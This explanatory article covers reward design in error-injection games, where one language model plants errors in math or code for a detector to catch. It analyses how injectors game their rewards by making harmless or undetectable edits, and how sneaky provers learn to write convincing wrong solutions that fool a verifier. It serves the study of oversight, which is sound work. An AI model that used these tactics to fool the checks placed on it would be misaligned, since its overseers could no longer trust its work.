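# Reward design for models that plant errors for a detector to find

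## What is an error-injection game, and what does the injector's reward decide?

An error-injection game is a method of training a language model to find mistakes. One model, the injector, takes a correct piece of work, such as a step in a mathematical solution or a working program, and edits it to introduce an error. A second model, the detector, reads the edited work and judges whether it is correct. Both then learn from the result. Papers also call the injector a sneaky generator, a challenger or a bug-injection agent, and the detector a critic, a verifier or a reward model. The usual purpose is to train a detector that could take over part of the checking, because language models produce more mathematics and code than people can check.

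The injector's reward is harder to design than the detector's, because a detector's verdict is right or wrong, while nobody can directly measure how good an error is. Designers can reward the injector whenever the detector misses the edit, or only when the missed edit is a real error. They can also add a bonus for subtle or very damaging errors and penalise edits that change nothing of substance. These choices influence which errors the injector favours, and the detector trains only on the errors the injector produces.

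### Why plant errors at all?

An alternative to planting errors is to collect the mistakes that models and people already make. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this is difficult for step-by-step mathematics. Finding the faulty step in a strong model's solution takes an expert. An answer key can be used to check the final answer, but not each step. Labels also become outdated, because newer models make different mistakes from the ones the experts marked.

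Collecting natural errors can take a lot of work, as security flaws show. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Public records usually list the change that fixed a flaw but not the one that caused it, so an automated agent traced each flaw back through the project's history. Where possible, the pipeline then replayed an attack on the code before the change, after it, and after the repair. This produced 265 cases, 48 of which needed human judgement to settle. That is a reasonable number for a test set but small for a training set.

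Planted errors also go stale quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code-review agents on real bugs, reports that frontier models' detection rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July. Errors chosen to challenge the February model would have lost much of their value by summer.

A fixed set of artificial errors solves the scarcity of examples, but it goes stale. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that existing bug-generation pipelines do not adapt to the model being trained, so they cannot supply harder examples as it improves. An injector that learns alongside the detector might supply them. It also produces its own labels, since the designers know exactly which line it changed, but those labels can be wrong because changing a line does not always break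 it.

### One round, step by step

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) includes a puzzle that serves as an example here. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double; if it is even, all even faces halve. What is the chance of a 2 on the second roll? An odd first roll has probability 1/3 and leaves two 2s among the six faces. An even first roll has probability 2/3 and leaves one 2. The answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

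1. The designers start from correct work. This may be a reference solution from a dataset, a model's solution that reached the right answer, or a program that passes its tests.
2. The injector edits it. It might write that the die has three odd faces. It might also leave every number alone and take the plain average of 2/6 and 1/6, which gives 1/4. The injector of Chen and colleagues first picks one of five error types, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and then rewrites the step to match.
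3. A validity check decides, independently of the detector, whether the edit made the work wrong. For code the check can be a test suite. For mathematics, Chen and colleagues have a model finish the solution repeatedly, from the original step and from the edited one. They keep the pair only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the edited version never does.
4. The detector gives its verdict. It sees the problem, the work so far and the step in question, and it flags the step or lets it pass. It has to see untouched steps as well, or flagging everything would be a perfect strategy. Juneja and colleagues make half of its training steps correct ones.
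5. Both models receive a reward, which is simply a number. If one player's gain always equals the other's loss, the game is zero-sum; otherwise it is general-sum.
6. Training updates both models. Juneja and colleagues alternate, changing one model for five small steps while the other stays frozen. Chen and colleagues play a large batch of rounds first and train on the record afterwards. In games about code a single model often plays both parts under different instructions.

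### The three outcomes

For the injector, an attempt can end in three ways: the edit contains no real error, it contains one that the detector catches, or it contains one that the detector misses. Let *v* be the probability that an attempt produces a real error, *d* the probability that the detector flags a real error, and *f* the probability that it flags correct work.

Here are three kinds of attempt, with invented numbers. A harmless rewording ("two of the six faces are odd" in place of "there are two odd faces") is never an error, so *v* = 0, and the detector raises a false alarm with probability *f* = 0.05. A blatant error (three odd faces) is always real and nearly always caught, so *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.95. An ambitious attempt at a subtle error, like the plain average, produces a real error half the time and is seldom caught when it does, so *v* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, with *f* = 0.05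 again.

| Outcome | Chance | Harmless rewording | Blatant error | Ambitious subtle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real error | 1 − *v* | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Real error, caught | *v* × *d* | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Real error, missed | *v* × (1 − *d*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Half of the ambitious attempts fail to be errors at all because the closer an edit stays to sound reasoning, the more likely it is to remain sound. For example, taking the plain average is wrong for this die, but it would be right for a die with three odd and three even faces, so an injector that made the same edit there would have planted no error.

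The injector's reward puts a price on each row. Write *r*₀ for the reward when there is no real error, *r*₁ when the detector catches a real one and *r*₂ when it misses one. An attempt then earns, on average,

(1 − *v*) *r*₀ + *v d r*₁ + *v* (1 − *d*) *r*₂.

If the designers skip the validity check and base the reward only on the detector's verdict, the top row splits in two. A harmless edit that the detector lets through, which happens with probability (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*), then earns the same reward as a real error that the detector misses.

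A detector has the most to learn from the outcome in the bottom row. The ambitious attempt produces that outcome 40% of the time, the blatant error 5% of the time, and the rewording never. But the ambitious attempt also fails half the time, and whether an injector keeps making it depends on how the reward for a failed attempt compares with the reward for a safe and obvious one.

### How a number changes a model

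In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure scores it with a single number (a scalar reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score doesn't include the reason for it, so if harmless edits and easily spotted edits both score −1, the injector's reward doesn't distinguish between them.

A score also needs a baseline, which is often the average score of several attempts at the same task. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives this group-relative advantage as an attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

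Suppose the detector reads the same planted error four times, with some randomness in its reasoning, and catches it once. A right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful reading an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four readings catch the error, or all four miss it, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the detector learns nothing from this reward.

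All four readings agree in about 81% of groups for the blatant error (*d* = 0.95) and in about 41% for the subtle one (*d* = 0.2) when it is real. Drawing more samples helps, but it may take many. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of attempts before a group holds at least one success and one failure as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is the chance of success. That is 3 attempts at *p* = 0.5, about 10 at 0.1, and about 20 at 0.95.

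Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive factor, makes practically no difference to the advantages once the formula has divided by the spread. For example, changing the four rewards above to 1, −1, −1, −1 leaves the advantages at +1.73 and −0.58. The order of the three outcomes still matters, as does the position of the middle one between the other two. A penalty and a reward of zero can therefore have the same effect on training. This holds less strictly where a method subtracts the average without dividing, as Chen and colleagues do, because the scale of the rewards then still affects how far each update moves the model.

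### Four courses the training can take

Ideally, the game produces a curriculum, a sequence of planted errors that grows harder as the detector improves. A rising win rate for the injector is poor evidence of a curriculum, because the detector may have got worse. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test, which freezes one player and tracks how the other performs against it over training. If later injectors beat the same earlier opponent more often, and later opponents do better against the same earlier injector, both have improved at the game.

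Cycling means that the two models return to earlier strategies without improving overall. For example, an injector might plant arithmetic slips until the detector checks all the arithmetic but gets worse at catching unit errors. The injector then switches to unit errors, the detector learns to catch those but gets worse at arithmetic, and arithmetic slips work again. Each change looks like progress against the current opponent. A detector that misses errors an older version caught is a sign of cycling. Juneja and colleagues guard against this by mixing errors from past injectors into the detector's training.

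In a collapse, the injector concentrates on a few kinds of error. A reward for single edits doesn't encourage variety, so the injector benefits from repeating one trick for as long as it works. When Wei and colleagues gave their injector only a plain instruction to plant a bug, the bugs shrank to superficial one-line changes.

Saturation occurs when one side wins almost every round, so the rewards no longer separate better behaviour from worse. This can stall training even while the game continues, because every attempt in a silent group earns the same reward and the group gives no group-relative signal. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, counted silent groups in a game about code, with four repair attempts for each planted bug. Of 63 groups, 47 failed on every attempt and 3 succeeded on every attempt, so 79.4% gave no such signal. All of those bugs had passed the validity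 check.

The four can overlap. When an injector has collapsed onto one kind of error, the game saturates if the detector learns to catch that kind and the injector finds no other. A cycle starts if the injector instead returns to a kind of error that the detector once caught but no longer catches.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Much of the evidence about injector rewards comes from games that replace the detector with a fixer, a model that has to repair the planted error. These games suit code because a test suite can check both the bug and the repair. The bug is valid if some test fails, and the repair is good if all tests pass.

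The fixer has an easier start than a detector, though, because it knows that something is wrong. The fixer of Choi and colleagues also sees the output of the failing tests, and that of Wei and colleagues receives the tests that its repair must satisfy. False alarms (*f* in the outcome table) have no counterpart here, and neither do harmless rewordings, which the tests filter out before the fixer sees them. How much the test output helps depends on the bug. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 faulty programs with and without it. The model repaired 67.7% of the bugs that people had planted either way, but on mistakes that a smaller language model had made by itself, the test output raised the repair rate from 17.3% to 50.4%. Even without the output, GPT-5.2 knew that each program was faulty. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 1,663 tasks, gives agents no bug report, so they must discover and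 fix bugs by themselves.

The detector's task is easier in another respect, because random answers are right half the time on a balanced mix, while a random patch almost never passes the tests. A verdict without an explanation can also be right for the wrong reason. In the security study by Yang and colleagues, reviewers got credit only for explaining the actual flaw. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer had reported a problem in a file containing the flaw but argued for a different mechanism. Those reports would have earned a reward given for flagging alone. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) describes a game between these two kinds, in which the detector earns its main reward for judging correctly whether an answer contains an error and an additional one if its diagnosis lets another model correct the answer.

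Detection and repair rates also differ when measured side by side. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked older models to check their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of them as wrong but corrected only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer without any diagnosis. The study is small and the models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a low repair rate need not mean a low detection rate.

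The difference between repairing an error and detecting it matters for any reward that increases with difficulty. Deleting a whole module from a program causes damage that is easy to see but laborious to undo, while changing a "less than" to a "less than or equal to" is hard to notice but takes one character to fix. A repair game can therefore rate the deleted module as the harder error, even though it is easier to detect. Findings about silent groups, or about an injector that repeats one trick, should carry over from repair to detection fairly well, since they depend on how rewards train a model. Findings about which errors count as hard need a fresh test with a detector, and a repair game cannot show whether a reward makes the detector more likely to flag correct work.

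## What happens when the injector is paid only for going undetected?

The simplest reward gives the injector 1 if the detector leaves its edit unflagged and 0 otherwise. It takes few resources because it needs no validity check, and it makes the injector's goal directly opposed to the detector's. But an injector earns the most by planting no error, as the three attempts at the die puzzle show. The harmless rewording earns 0.95 on average, because the detector flags it only by false alarm. The ambitious attempt at a subtle error earns 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.875, and the blatant error earns 0.05.

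This doesn't depend on the invented numbers. The average reward for any attempt is

(1 − *v*)(1 − *f*) + *v*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *f* − *v*(*d* − *f*).

As long as the detector flags real errors more often than correct work (*d* > *f*), raising the chance of planting a real error lowers the reward. The incentive to plant nothing also grows as the detector improves, whereas a curriculum should push the injector towards harder errors. If the detector learns to catch 60% of the subtle errors instead of 20%, the reward for the ambitious attempt drops to 0.675, while the reward for the rewording stays at 0.95.

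The harm to the detector depends on how the designers label the edits. If they count every edited step as wrong, edits that only reword a correct step train the detector to flag correct work. Labeling the edits properly requires checking whether each edited step is still valid, and the designers might as well use that check in the injector's reward too.

### Errors that no detector could find

An injector can also earn 0.95 with an edit that is always wrong, provided that nothing the detector sees reveals the error. Suppose a program retries a failed network request five times because a contract requires it, and the injector changes the five to a three. A test based on the contract would fail, so the error is real. A detector that sees only the code cannot determine which number is right, so it flags the edit no more often than correct work (*d* = *f*). A validity check does not stop this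 exploit, and the detector can learn only to guess.

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds met the same problem earlier. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had one model, the adversary, build mazes for another, the agent, to solve. A minimax adversary gets more reward the worse the agent does, so it is rewarded for walling off the goal. Agents trained this way learned to solve mazes no longer than the ones solved by agents trained on random layouts.

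An alternative, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the adversary with the difference between the two agents' scores, so the adversary gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and another difficult maze in 18%, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against the minimax adversary. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the minimax adversary could push at full strength, the robot's score fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

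An error-injection game could use this idea by rewarding the injector for errors that one detector misses and another catches. If the two detectors had the same false-alarm rate, harmless rewordings and undetectable errors would earn nothing on average. But a fair error that is so hard that both detectors miss it would also earn nothing.

Language models can drift the same way. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a challenger to write requests on which a solver scores badly. After 1,000 rounds, one request was for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. Some runs ended in what they call "adversarial nonsense", which they countered by adding a quality score to both players' rewards, so that the game was no longer zero-sum. Rewarding the challenger for the solver's failures doesn't ruin every run, though. In their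 benchmark tests, the versions with and without the quality score won 40.6% and 40.1% of comparisons with the starting model.

### When pay that ignores the truth makes sense

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) deliberately gives one model a reward that ignores the truth. That model, the prover, sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker verifier. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes". The prover therefore gains by helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and by deceiving it when the correct answer is no. The game was meant to teach the verifier to accept only claims it could check for itself, so that a good prover could always convince it of a truth and no prover could convince it of a falsehood.

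Whether this works depends partly on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, a failure they call "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the reliable checking procedures.

Anil and colleagues also tested the incentive on small images containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of an image, and the prover indicated where to look while always arguing for the same colour. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, stayed at 0.99. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped scored zero on the same test. These are toy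 tasks, but the frozen-verifier test is demanding.

The same kind of reward fails for an injector because the injector controls *v* in the formula above and the prover does not. The prover cannot change the colour of the plus sign, so on a "no" question it can earn its reward only by deceiving. The injector's own edit determines whether the work is wrong, so it can avoid the risk of detection by leaving the work correct. Rewarding only evasion becomes more workable if the designers restrict the injector's control over *v* or change what counts as evasion.

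### Restricting the injector to fixed rules

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) takes the first course with BugLab, a system for Python code. The injector can only pick a place in a function and apply a ready-made rewriting rule, which swaps in a wrong variable, exchanges two arguments, or changes an operator or a constant. Even one short function offered 63 such rewrites. The detector has to locate the bug and undo it, or answer that there is none. Training pushes the injector towards whichever of its sampled rewrites the detector handled worst.

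In this game, the injector no longer benefits from openly planting nothing, because the right answer for unchanged code is "no bug" and the injector gains only if the detector raises a false alarm. The injector also learned to plant somewhat harder bugs. Allamanis and colleagues saved a copy of it every day and tested the copies against one fixed detector from another run. Over six days, the share of bugs that this detector located and repaired fell from 64.2% to 60.5%. However, the mix of bugs was not realistic, as argument swaps made up 23.8% of the planted bugs but only 11.9% of a collection of 2,374 real ones.

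Gaps in the rules let both exploits return. Python's `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower value, so changing `x.find(y) == -1` to `x.find(y) <= -1` makes no difference. The game still counted such rewrites as bugs, and the trained detector later "repaired" lines like these in real code. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that many of the changed constants were not bugs either, since a default such as the number of retries can often take several reasonable values. They suggest Dennis and colleagues' approach as a possible remedy.

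The learned injector had mixed effects on the detector. Compared with training on randomly chosen rewrites, it raised the share of real bugs located and repaired from 21.2% to 24.2% for one of two network designs. On the repaired versions of those functions, the share correctly passed as bug-free fell from 47.5% to 32.9%. Harmless edits labelled as bugs would cause such a drop, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Some of the drop may only reflect a detector that flags code more readily, because a measure that covers all alarm thresholds improved from 0.108 to 0.160. In practice, most warnings were false alarms, with only 19 real bugs among 1,000 warnings about popular Python packages.

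### Paying for a wrong final answer

Fixed rules suit code better than mathematics. A mistake like taking the plain average in the die puzzle is hard to write down as a general rewriting rule. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, give the injector more freedom and change what it earns its reward for. Their method, GASP, has no detector that gives a verdict. Instead a solver continues the damaged solution, and the injector earns

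*R* = 1 − *r*, where *r* = 1 if the solver's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

A round starts with a problem that the model solves reliably. The model writes a correct solution, and the method cuts it off at 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of its length. The injector then rewrites about the next 10% of the solution, and the solver has to continue from there without any warning that something may be wrong. One model plays both roles, training for five steps as the solver and then five as the injector.

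This reverses the incentive to plant nothing. Let *h* be the chance that the solver fails after a harmless edit and *m* the chance that it fails after a real error. The injector's average reward is *h* + *v*(*m* − *h*), which rises with *v* as long as real errors make the solver fail more often than harmless edits do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the solver fails after 5% of harmless rewordings, 20% of blatant errors and 60% of subtle ones. The rewording then earns 0.05, the blatant error 0.20 and the ambitious attempt 0.325. The method also limits the damage from undetectable errors, because the solver still has the original question and can work out the answer from scratch.

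Using only problems that the model reliably solves keeps *h* low. Li and colleagues started from 7,500 competition problems and kept those that the untrained model got right in all four attempts. But a problem that the model solves only 80% of the time still passes this filter with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the injector will sometimes earn a reward for a failure that would have happened anyway.

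Li and colleagues trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured recovery as the share of correct final answers on school mathematics problems after GPT-5 corrupted part of the solution. For diagnosis, a model had to find the first wrong step in a given solution and explain the mistake. The scores below, in percent, cover problems the models solved reliably without corruption. "Game only" means the contest between injector and solver alone. Full GASP adds repair guidance, in which the solver also imitates its own short corrections.

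| Model | Recovery: before | Game only | Full GASP | Diagnosis: before | Game only | Full GASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 | 34.4 | 95.6 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 87.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 | 36.7 | 98.6 | 13.8 | 18.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 40.5 | 98.2 | 15.4 | 22.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 98.7 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 95.1 |

The diagnosis scores matter most for oversight, because training rewarded the solver only for correct final answers, not for locating errors. But most of the gain depends on the repair guidance, and the game alone adds only 4 to 9 points to diagnosis. The scores are also lower when the tests include problems that the models do not solve reliably. The smallest model's diagnosis score after full training is then 43.7% instead of 87.4%. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models flag errors in correct solutions. When the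 trained models were given their own wrong solutions, they corrected only 6% to 11% of them, though this test is harder because the models had already failed these problems.

Li and colleagues credit the injector with creating a curriculum, but their evidence is indirect. They compared final scores after training with different injectors, keeping the repair guidance throughout, and did not test successive injectors against a frozen solver. On the full set of problems, the smallest model recovered in 30.8% of cases when its injector stayed frozen, 74.2% when GPT-5 served as an unchanging injector, and 78.5% when the injector learned. The learning injector beat GPT-5 for all four models, by about 3 to 5 points, even though GPT-5 also wrote the corruptions in the test. So training the injector clearly helps, but a strong injector that never learns produces most of the gain.

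### Does a wrong final answer prove that the edit was an error?

GASP instructs the injector to make at least one mathematical statement false, but nothing checks that it does. The reward depends only on the solver's answer, so any text that leads the solver to a wrong answer earns the reward.

Even true statements can lower a model's accuracy. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models in the middle of correct solutions and altered the text in seven ways. A paraphrase that kept the meaning lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed phrases of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" that help a model catch its own mistakes. Irrelevant text can do more harm. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) inserted a piece of the model's own reasoning about a different question. On problems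 that all 15 of their models had solved in eight attempts out of eight, the models then answered correctly in only 74.9% of cases in mathematics and 59.1% in code.

A solver may also run out of tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before it finishes reasoning. Li and colleagues capped its output in training at 1,024 tokens, and von Recum and colleagues found that noise and planted errors can lengthen a model's reasoning by more than 200%. An edit could therefore earn the injector its reward just by provoking long rechecking. If the same cap applied in GASP's tests, it might help explain the very low starting scores. Qwen3-8B recovered in 14.7% of cases there but in 85.9% of the mathematics cases of Li and Goyal, who allowed 32,000 tokens. GPT-5's targeted errors were probably also harder to recover from than stray text.

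The inference also fails in the other direction. A solver can overlook a false statement and still get the right answer, for instance by recomputing the quantity or never using it. The injector then gets no reward for a real error that went unnoticed.

This matters little for training a solver. The solver should withstand both distracting and false text, and its reward depends only on the right final answer, not on a label for the edit. A detector does need that label, because if the designers took every wrong final answer as proof of a planted error, the detector would learn to flag sentences that are true but distracting.

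## How can the reward depend on whether the planted error is real?

The validity check that labels the detector's training data can also determine the injector's reward, so that the injector is rewarded for evading the detector only when the planted error is real. Designers still have to choose the rewards for attempts that contain no error and for errors that the detector catches. The check also has to be reliable enough to train on.

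### Validity first, persuasion second

The idea comes from games in which a model writes whole solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the game of Anil and colleagues to school mathematics. One language model, the prover, receives a problem and is meant to write a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role. A smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. The sneaky prover resembles an injector, except that it writes a whole solution and has no correct one to edit. The validity check is simple, because a program compares the final answer with the known one.

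Let *s* be the verifier's score, and let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. Kirchner and colleagues require a reward *r*(*s*, *q*) with two properties:

- *r*(*s*₁, 1) > *r*(*s*₂, 0) for any two scores, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not.
- *r*(*s*₁, 1) > *r*(*s*₂, 1) whenever *s*₁ > *s*₂, so among the solutions that fit, the more convincing one earns more.

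Under these conditions, a sneaky prover gains nothing from a correct solution, however convincing it is. Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits to its strategy first, the stable outcomes are exactly those in which the helpful prover always convinces the verifier and no wrong solution does. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any output, which no language model can do.

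They then tried two rewards in practice. The "correctness-gated" reward follows both conditions: a solution that fits the role earns its score, and any other earns −2. The "signed relative" reward first subtracts the average score of the batch. Every solution with a below-average score gets −1, whether or not it fits the role. An above-average solution earns its relative score if it fits the role and loses that amount if it does not. For four sneaky solutions with invented scores, the two rewards are:

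| Sneaky prover's solution | Score | Correctness-gated | Signed relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right and convincing | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Right and unconvincing | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |

The gated reward ranks an unconvincing error above a correct solution, while the signed relative reward treats the two alike. The signed relative reward therefore breaks the first condition, but training went better with it. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover soon gave wrong answers almost every time but became convincing only slowly. The number of training steps it needed to fool the verifier rose from round to round with the signed relative reward, but did not rise consistently with the gated one. The flaws also became more localised with the signed relative reward. When GPT-4 rated fragments of the sneaky solutions, the average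 rating went up while the worst fragment stayed clearly flawed. The comparison is not quite fair to the gated reward, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the verifier's data mixture for the signed relative one.

The paper attributes the difference to style: under the gated reward, the helpful and sneaky roles quickly start writing differently, and the verifier learns to recognise the style without checking the mathematics. An error-injection game has the same weakness if all the correct steps come from one source and all the wrong ones from the injector. Harmless edits are useless as planted errors, but if they are labelled correct, they could help by showing the detector that a step can come from the injector and still be correct.

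Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which amounts to rewarding evasion without checking validity. In the early rounds, the prover still ended up with mostly wrong answers, because it had found wrong solutions that the verifier scored above correct ones. In the earlier notation, *d* had dropped below *f*. This is consistent with the finding that an injector rewarded only for evasion does best by planting nothing. An injector also starts with a correct solution, while a prover has to work for one.

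A sneaky prover that cannot solve the problem has a further difficulty, because it may stumble on the right answer while trying to avoid it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, remove this difficulty by giving the deceiving model the true answer. They also split the helpful role in two. A solver trains only for correct answers, and a "translator" then rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the answer unchanged. The deceiving translator earns

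- −2 if its answer is correct,
- −2 if its answer is wrong but the verifier's score is no better than the group's average,
- the normalised score, which is positive, if its answer is wrong and the score is above average.

Like the signed relative reward, this rewards an unconvincing error no more than no error at all. The deceiving translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier became more robust, although there were only two rounds. The split also preserved the solver's accuracy (56.9% against 57.0%), while a single prover trained in the older way reached only 22.3%. An injector doesn't need to be given the true answer, since the correct step it edits already contains what it has to avoid.

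### What should a caught error earn?

Two games that plant errors in single steps of a mathematical solution differ in how the reward depends on whether the error is real. Chen and colleagues start both players from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Before the game, they train the injector on 13,000 human-labelled pairs of correct and incorrect steps, along with GPT-4's descriptions of how to get from one to the other. During the game, the injector edits steps from correct solutions by three other models. Juneja and colleagues use an 8-billion-parameter model for each player, and their injector edits the reference solutions of a competition dataset.

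The detector earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one in both games. The injector of Chen and colleagues earns +1 for a valid error that the detector misses and −1 for anything else. Juneja and colleagues add a middle step:

- +1 for a valid error that the detector misses,
- 0 for a valid error that the detector catches,
- −1 for an edit that contains no error.

That makes their game general-sum. The two rewards add up to 1 when the detector catches an error, but both players get −1 when it flags a harmless edit.

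The three attempts at the die puzzle show the effect of the middle step. The table lists the average reward, calculated with the formula, under both designs and under a plain reward of 1 for a valid error that the detector misses and 0 otherwise.

| Reward for no error / caught / missed | Harmless rewording | Blatant error | Ambitious subtle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
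| −1 / −1 / +1 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.20 |
| −1 / 0 / +1 | −1 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

The harmless rewording, which ranked first when only evasion was rewarded, ranks last under all three designs. The first two rows give the same ranking because −1 / −1 / +1 is the plain reward doubled and shifted down by 1. Adding the middle step ranks the blatant error above the subtle one. The average reward is then *v*(2 − *d*) − 1, which exceeds 0.05 for the subtle attempt only if *v* is above about 0.58, so an injector that succeeds in planting subtle errors only half the time earns more by planting blatant ones.

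Shifting and rescaling the rewards makes practically no difference, so each of these designs can be described by one number. If the reward is 0 for no error and 1 for a missed error, that number is *m*, the reward for a caught error. Chen and colleagues use *m* = 0, and Juneja and colleagues use *m* = 0.5. The subtle attempt has a higher expected reward than the blatant error once *v* exceeds about 0.06 at *m* = 0, 0.34 at *m* = 0.25 and 0.58 at *m* = 0.5. If the detector learns to catch 60% of the subtle errors instead of 20%, the threshold rises to 0.13 at *m* = 0 and to 0.75 at *m* = 0.5. A high *m* therefore makes the injector more cautious as the detector improves.

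This need not keep the injector stuck on blatant errors. It earns a higher average reward from errors that are slightly harder to catch, provided it can plant them reliably. With *v* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.7, for example, the average under the middle-step reward is 0.17. The injector can therefore improve gradually as long as such intermediate errors exist.

The middle step, a separate reward for caught errors, also helps early in training, when successes are rare. Before the game began, Chen and colleagues' injector produced an error that passed their check in 21.5% of attempts, and the detector missed 20.6% of those errors, so only about 4% of attempts would have earned +1. If attempts are compared in groups of four, about 83% of groups would contain no success and give no training signal. Rewarding caught errors separately would lower that share to about 38%, because the injector could learn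 to plant errors before learning to hide them.

### How the choice of training examples changes the reward

Chen and colleagues instead deal with rare successes by picking 2,000 training examples for each of the three outcomes from the rounds they have played. At the rates just given, collecting 2,000 missed errors takes about 45,000 attempts.

This selection changes the effective reward. The average reward in the balanced set is −1/3, so after subtraction a missed error has an advantage of +4/3, while a caught error or an edit with no valid error has −2/3. But edits with no valid error made up 78.5% of the attempts and caught errors only 17%, and each now makes up a third of the set. On average, a caught error is therefore penalized about 4.6 times as much as an edit with no valid error. Multiplying each advantage by the factor by which selection changes that outcome's share gives an effective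 reward of roughly −0.3 for no valid error, −1.3 for a caught error and +10 for a missed one.

For the three attempts at the die puzzle, the averages are now −0.3 for the rewording, −0.7 for the blatant error and +3.7 for the subtle one. The subtle error still scores far higher than the others, but the rewording, which plants no error, now scores better than the blatant error. These figures are rough, since they describe only the start of training and Chen and colleagues also penalise the injector for moving far from its initial behaviour.

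The most direct evidence that an injector needs a penalty for failing to plant an error comes from an injector they trained without failed edits, using only valid errors, caught or missed. The share of its edits that passed the check fell from 21.5% to 12.1%. Leaving out failed edits is equivalent to giving them an advantage of zero, which is better than the negative advantage of a caught error, so training favoured harmless edits over errors that were likely to be caught. The injector also did not become better at hiding the errors it did plant. The original detector missed 19.6% of them, compared with 32.5% for an injector trained on all three outcomes in its first round. After a second round with all three outcomes, the share of edits that passed the check rose to 33.6%.

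### Checking an edit by finishing the solution

All of these rewards need a way to tell a real error from a harmless edit. For mathematics, Chen and colleagues have the model that wrote the solution complete it repeatedly, and require at least 75% of completions to succeed before the edit and none after it. They considered having a language model judge the edit but rejected this as biased. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that, for code, three judges from two model families all accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs.

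The requirement on the original step helps avoid treating sound steps as errors. *SCAN* (2025) describes a common labelling rule that counts a step as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. Such labels depend on the completing model's ability, so a sound step in a hard problem can be labelled wrong because the model never finishes the problem. Chen and colleagues exclude most of these cases by requiring a high success rate before the edit. This also limits which steps they can use. About 90% of their training data comes from problems that the solver gets right in only one or two of four attempts, so a step usually meets the 75% requirement only if the solution up to that point has already made the rest easier.

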